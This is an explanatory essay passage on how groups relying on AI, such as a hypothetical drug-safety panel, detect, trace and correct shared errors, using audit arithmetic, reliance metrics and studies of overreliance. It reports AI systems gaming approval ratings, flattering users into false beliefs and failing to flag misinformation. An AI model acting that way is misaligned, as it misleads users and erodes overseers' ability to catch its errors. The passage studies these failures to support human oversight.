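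The AI writer's developers also trained it on past notes and ratings, so that it writes what the people who judge it will find helpful. Another program deletes its notes, sometimes after only three ratings, if they seem unlikely to win approval. Deleting these notes saves the volunteers' time, but an AI trained to win approval could learn to exploit whatever mistakes the raters share. Neither study measured whether the AI's notes were true. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it appeared before AI writers joined.

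*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in which an AI drafts a note and people can suggest revisions as well as rate it. This may produce better notes, but everyone starts from the AI's draft, so the arrangement loses the protection of having people answer before they see the AI's answer.

### What independence costs

Collecting independent judgements takes time, and the delay can do more harm than the errors those judgements prevent. Suppose the panel waits one week on each of 10,000 questions to collect five independent votes. The votes add a net 61 correct rulings, which is about 164 weeks of delay for each one gained. If a week without a ruling is as harmful as a week with a wrong one, waiting is worthwhile only if a wrong ruling would last more than three years. With fifteen independent people, this threshold falls to about seven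 months.

The panel could avoid most of this delay by sending hospitals the AI's answer at once as a provisional ruling and collecting the votes afterwards. But it would have to hide the provisional ruling from its own members, which would be difficult if they worked in those hospitals. Hospitals would also have to be willing to change what they do a week later if the final ruling was different.

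Independence also means making less use of what the AI knows. An AI might find six relevant patient records among a million, and members who answered without its help would never see them. The panel could show members those six records and withhold the AI's conclusion, but the AI would still have chosen which records they saw. Selected facts can mislead people even if every one is true, as the simulations of truthful but sycophantic chatbots showed.

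One compromise is to divide the members. Three could work from the evidence the AI found, while the other two search for themselves. Those two would miss more evidence and would probably be less accurate, but a mistake in the AI's choice of evidence couldn't mislead them.

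## How does a group notice a shared error and recover from it?

Two panel members who search for their own evidence may find something that contradicts a ruling the whole panel accepted months ago. The panel then has to trace what it has built on the false ruling, replace the ruling, and keep working in the meantime. Detecting the error and each of these later steps require something that doesn't come from the AI that made the error. The table shows these steps for the false January entry on heart rhythm.

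| Step | What the panel has to do | What it needs apart from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that the drug does affect heart rhythm | Patients' heart tracings, or answers that members wrote down before seeing the AI's |
| Trace | Find the two drug combinations it approved because of the entry, and the hospitals that copied all three rulings | A record of which rulings depend on which, and a list of who received them |
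| Replace | Establish the right answer and get hospitals to adopt it | The original trial data, and people with the authority to withdraw a ruling |
| Keep working | Answer other questions during the inquiry | Members who can judge without the AI, or another AI whose errors the panel has measured |

The AI could still help by searching thousands of guidelines for copies of the January ruling, much faster than a person could. But if it still gives the wrong answer about heart rhythm, it will probably find nothing wrong with the rulings that depend on that answer.

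### How long can an error go unnoticed?

As an illustration, suppose an AI adds 500 claims a week to a medical database, and 2% of them are false. People audit a random 5% of the claims and recognise 60% of the false ones they see.

Ten false claims enter the database each week, and the auditors catch each one with a probability of 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.03. On average, they make their first catch after about 33 false claims (1/0.03), or 3.3 weeks. If their recognition rate falls to 30%, perhaps because they have lost skills by relying on the AI, the average rises to about 67 false claims, or 6.7 weeks.

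| Share audited | False claims recognised | Average time to first catch | False claims by then | Chance of no catch in ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 3.3 weeks | 33 | 5% |
| 5% | 30% | 6.7 weeks | 67 | 22% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.3 weeks | 33 | 5% |

The number of false claims that enter the database before auditors catch one depends, on average, only on the share of claims they audit and how often they recognize a false one. If the AI improved until only 0.2% of its claims were false, about 33 false claims would still enter before the first catch, but this would take 33 weeks instead of 3.3. A group with a very accurate AI can therefore go a long time without any sign that its audits work.

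When the auditors first catch a false claim, they correct only that one and leave the other 32 in the database. At this rate, they remove about three false claims every ten weeks while a hundred new ones enter.

The example assumes that auditors never reject a true claim. If they wrongly rejected 5% of the true claims they checked, they would raise about 1.2 false alarms a week and 0.3 real ones. Four out of five alarms would be false, and people might stop investigating them.

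Above all, the example assumes that errors are independent, so the auditors have a 60% chance of recognising each false claim they check, regardless of what they missed before. Real errors often share a cause. Suppose each fault in the AI produces ten false claims a week, and the auditors always recognise false claims from 60% of faults but never those from the other 40%. They would still recognise 60% of the false claims they check, on average. They would catch a recognisable fault after two weeks on average, but they would never catch the others, even if they audited every claim. Adding auditors with the same training wouldn't help. The group would need a different kind of evidence, such as patient outcomes.

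When errors share a cause, finding one helps people find the others, which isn't true of independent errors. For example, if an auditor discovers that a claim about kidney patients is false because the AI misread a unit of measurement, she can search for every other claim that uses that unit.

### Would people reject a wrong answer?

A group can measure its auditors' recognition rate by planting errors. Someone outside the audit mixes known false claims into the sample, counts how many the auditors reject, and removes every planted claim before it can enter the database. With 40 planted errors, auditors whose true rate is 60% would usually score between 45% and 75%, so the test would probably reveal a fall to 30%.

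The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones. A test based on invented errors probably overstates how well auditors would recognise errors nobody thought to invent. Mistakes the AI has made, such as the heart-rhythm entry, make a better test if the auditors don't already know about them.

It's harder to measure what people do when the AI's answer differs from their own. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that people's stated trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether they rely on AI when they should. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes another common measure, the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their first answer to the AI's. But this fraction rises whether people switch to right answers or wrong ones.

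About half of the experiments in the review therefore used separate rates for accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Participants answer a question, see the AI's answer and then answer again. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is

RAIR = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right.

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is

RSR = right answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

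Suppose a panel member is right 70% of the time on her own, the AI is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the AI could correct her on 285 and mislead her on 35. The table shows the results of three ways she might respond.

| How she responds to disagreement | RAIR | RSR | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts the AI's answer | 100% | 0% | 95.0% |
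| Keeps her own answer in a random tenth of cases | 90% | 10% | 92.5% |
| Usually switches, but often spots wrong advice | 95% | 60% | 95.7% |

Final accuracy hardly distinguishes a member who never rejects wrong advice from one who rejects it 60% of the time. The two rates do. If she switches without any sense of when the AI is right, they add up to 100%, and anything above that means she can tell right advice from wrong to some extent. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the rates in a ratio,

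RAIR / (1 − RSR),

which is 1 for the first two responses and about 2.4 for the third.

RSR takes a long time to measure in ordinary work, because only 35 questions in 1,000 count towards it. Planting wrong advice among old cases would measure it faster. Also, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used laypeople or crowd workers, who are unlike the panel's members.

Neither rate can reveal an error that the person and the AI share. In the example, both are wrong on 15 of the 1,000 questions. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that such cases don't clearly show whether the person relied on the AI, because she would have given the same answer without it. A panel could score well on both rates and still hold many false beliefs. It needs evidence about the answers themselves to find those beliefs.

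Agreement can make people less likely to look for an error. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that had examined photographs and technical specifications. Some people saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the cases so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not those two conclusions agreed.

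Seeing the two conclusions agree made people more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong, while seeing them disagree didn't change their decisions. People were right to ignore the disagreement, because in this experiment neither agreement nor disagreement indicated whether the advice was right. Before a panel shows its members several parts of an AI's answer, it should check on old cases whether the answer is more often right when the parts agree.

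Auditors may do better using the AI's evidence than its explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations more tended to report relying on it more. The relationships were fairly weak, and they may only mean that people who already doubted the AI were more likely to look at the evidence.

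### Will the AI or its users raise the alarm?

An AI could help a group detect errors by pointing out false claims that people repeat to it. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models for this behaviour and five others that they think help people stay in control of their decisions. They used AI to write 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour. Another AI, OpenAI's o3, then scored each model's replies, deducting points for specified faults.

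| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value that conflicts with an ordinary benefit, such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph with one false statement in it | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision and promises to follow it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for help with a problem without being told the answer | 33.5% |
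| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

The test on misinformation most closely resembles the panel's problem. The user doesn't ask the AI to check anything, so the AI has to mention the error unprompted. Models from most companies typically neither mentioned the false statement nor repeated it. If a panel member included the heart-rhythm error in a longer message, the AI might therefore reply helpfully without mentioning the error.

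A company's newer models can also do worse than its older ones on a particular behaviour. Several of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. This is another reason to repeat tests after every update.

But *HumanAgencyBench* measures only how models reply to a single message, not what happens in longer conversations or whether the replies change what real people believe or do. The scores also depend on contestable judgements about what supports human agency. The o3 model's scores agreed moderately with the average scores of human raters (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), while individual raters agreed less with the average of the others (0.32). Sturgeon and colleagues say that developers shouldn't treat the scores as targets.

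Real conversations can show whether users notice when an AI has misled them. In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for situations that could lead to what they call disempowerment, where users end up with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models rate the conversations and summarise the patterns.

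About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The usual cause was the AI flattering users by confirming what they already thought, and outright fabrication was rare. About one conversation in 2,100 showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Most of these users kept expressing the belief and showed no regret, even though some had acted on it by ending relationships or sending hostile messages.

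The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief got a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations with signs that users had acted against their values, such as regret about sending a message the AI had drafted, got one less often. Ratings can therefore reveal mistakes that people have recognised, but they may make an AI that spreads unrecognised errors look better than average. Hospitals that judged the panel's AI by doctors' satisfaction would have the same problem.

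The study had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that some users would have come to the same false beliefs without AI. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed anyone who discovered a mistake later and didn't return to report it, and they think their counts of actual harm are probably too low as a result. Their AI rater came within one severity level of human raters in more than 95% of test cases, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The results also come from one company's product and mostly concern personal life. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of harm, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software.

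### Removing an error from the record

Errors in science are hard to trace even after they have been publicly identified. In 2008, a medical journal retracted a 2005 trial of omega-3 supplements for patients with lung disease because its data were false. In *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report*, Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020) found that other researchers were still citing the trial eleven years later. Of the 112 citations made after the retraction whose wording they could examine, 107 didn't mention it had been retracted. By 2019, 148 papers had cited the trial directly and 2,542 had cited those papers.

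This was one paper, so the percentages may not be typical. But it shows why correcting the original isn't enough. A doctor who learned about the trial from a later article might never see the journal's notice. The panel would have the same problem with hospital guidelines, though records of where each claim came from would make copies of the January ruling easier to find.

The panel would also have to re-examine each ruling that relied on the entry. One of the two drug combinations may still be safe because a separate trial tested the drugs together, so cancelling both rulings automatically could introduce a new error.

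People may keep using a false claim even after they have read and understood the correction. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that oil paint and gas cylinders had been in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many people remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They did this less when the reports offered another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

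When the panel announces that its January ruling was wrong, it should therefore also explain how the drug affects heart rhythm, which patients are at risk and why the panel missed the risk, for example because the trials included nobody over 65. Doctors then have an accurate explanation to replace the old one.

A new answer from the same AI isn't enough to establish what that explanation should be. The supplier says it corrected the fault in March, but the new answer could also be wrong, so the panel still needs to check it against heart tracings or trial data.

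### Working without the AI

While the panel investigates, it has to decide whether to keep using the AI for other questions. If it suspended the AI altogether, the five people's majority vote would be wrong about 16 times in 100, compared with five times for the AI. If the panel knew how far the fault extended, it would usually do better to suspend the AI only for the kind of question the AI got wrong. When the panel doesn't know, or when the AI may have become much less accurate, the members need to be able to take over.

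Airlines have prepared for a similar problem for years, since pilots must take over if the autopilot fails. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly from a dangerous situation, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Since 2019, US rules have also required airline pilots to practise certain tasks by hand in a simulator, including flying at low speed and flying without reliable airspeed readings.

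Practice has to cover the skills that people lose. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even with little practice. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The researchers suggest that pilots may keep these skills better if they stay mentally engaged while supervising the automation.

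The study can't show exactly how much skill the pilots had lost, because it tested only 16 of them and had no earlier test of the same people. But the result is relevant to the panel, whose members need to recognise failures as well as take over. Pilots have an advantage over the panel because an alarm usually sounds when an autopilot disconnects, while an AI that starts giving wrong answers about kidney patients may write just as confidently as before.

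The panel could withdraw the AI from time to time to test how well its members decide without it. Members would answer old questions with known outcomes, so a poor result wouldn't harm patients. A hundred questions would be enough to distinguish a majority that is still right 84% of the time from one that has fallen to 68%. The panel should also record how long members take and how many questions they leave unanswered, because a group that needs a week for each ruling may be accurate but unable to keep up.

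Such a trial should use equally difficult questions each time and take place when the members' workload is normal. Otherwise, a bad result might only mean they were busy, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy study. Even after a good result, the group would still need to plant errors to test whether members notice the AI's mistakes while using it.

### Can the AI correct itself?

An AI that could reliably find its own mistakes would make recovery much faster. A designer might have the AI assess whether its reasoning justified each conclusion it reached, and withdraw the conclusion if not. Agolli (2026) calls this rule the veto and argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that it can make an AI worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

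Epistemic akrasia means believing something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't justify it. Many philosophers agree that nobody should hold both beliefs, but disagree about which one to give up. Others think both can be reasonable when the evidence supports a conclusion but a credible, mistaken warning suggests that the reasoning behind it was faulty.

The veto can be defended on practical grounds without settling this dispute. If warnings are usually right and the AI can't tell which ones are wrong, it will do better to give up every conclusion that receives a warning than to keep them all. Agolli accepts this but points out that the part of an AI that decides whether to keep a conclusion may have information that the part assessing the conclusion lacks.

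In his example, an evaluator has warned about 1,000 of an AI's conclusions, of which 900 are ill-founded and 100 are well-founded. The AI has an internal signal, such as a measure of confidence, that is present for 95 of the well-founded conclusions and 45 of the ill-founded ones. The AI keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. It earns one point for each well-founded conclusion it keeps and loses one point for each ill-founded conclusion it keeps.

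| What the AI does | Well-founded conclusions kept | Ill-founded conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up every conclusion with a warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keeps those with the signal | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Keeps those with the signal unless its self-assessment rejects them | 38 | 1 | 37 |

The self-assessment can't use the signal but has some information of its own, and it is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. Yet it rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions the AI would otherwise keep, and 57 of those 101 are well-founded. The veto changes the outcome only for these 101 conclusions, so the self-assessment's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the veto helps. For the same reason, people's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether they should overrule an AI.

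But which policy is better depends on the scoring. The veto removes 57 well-founded conclusions and 44 ill-founded ones, so it is the better policy if keeping an ill-founded conclusion does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as keeping a well-founded one does good. A drug-safety panel might easily judge that wrongly calling a drug safe does that much more harm than correctly calling one safe does good.

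Training an AI so that its conclusions and self-assessments always agree doesn't solve the problem. The AI could learn to increase agreement by abandoning good conclusions or by approving everything it concludes. Agolli contrasts the example with an auditing AI that wrongly concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the AI keeps it anyway. In this case the AI should drop the conclusion, but nobody could tell that from the disagreement alone.

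He recommends treating self-criticism as a reason to check a conclusion, but not as enough to withdraw it. In the example, checking the 101 disputed conclusions would find 44 of the 45 ill-founded ones that the AI had kept. The check has to use a different method from the one that produced the disputed reasoning. The AI can qualify its report or postpone an irreversible action while someone checks.

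Agolli chose the numbers to show that such a case is possible, and he acknowledges that nobody has shown that any current AI works this way. He cites suggestive evidence from a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues, in which a program that read a model's internal states distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than the model did when asked (0.85 against 0.74, where 0.5 is chance). But a right answer can come from bad reasoning, and no study has yet measured whether a model has a signal for sound reasoning. Agolli also cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, in which models that reviewed their answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

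For the medical database, the auditors could check every claim that the AI disputes in its self-assessment and a random sample of the rest. Checking the disputed claims would probably find more errors per hour of work. But if the same fault affected both the AI's conclusions and its self-assessments, the AI would not dispute the resulting false claims, and the auditors could find them only through the random sample.
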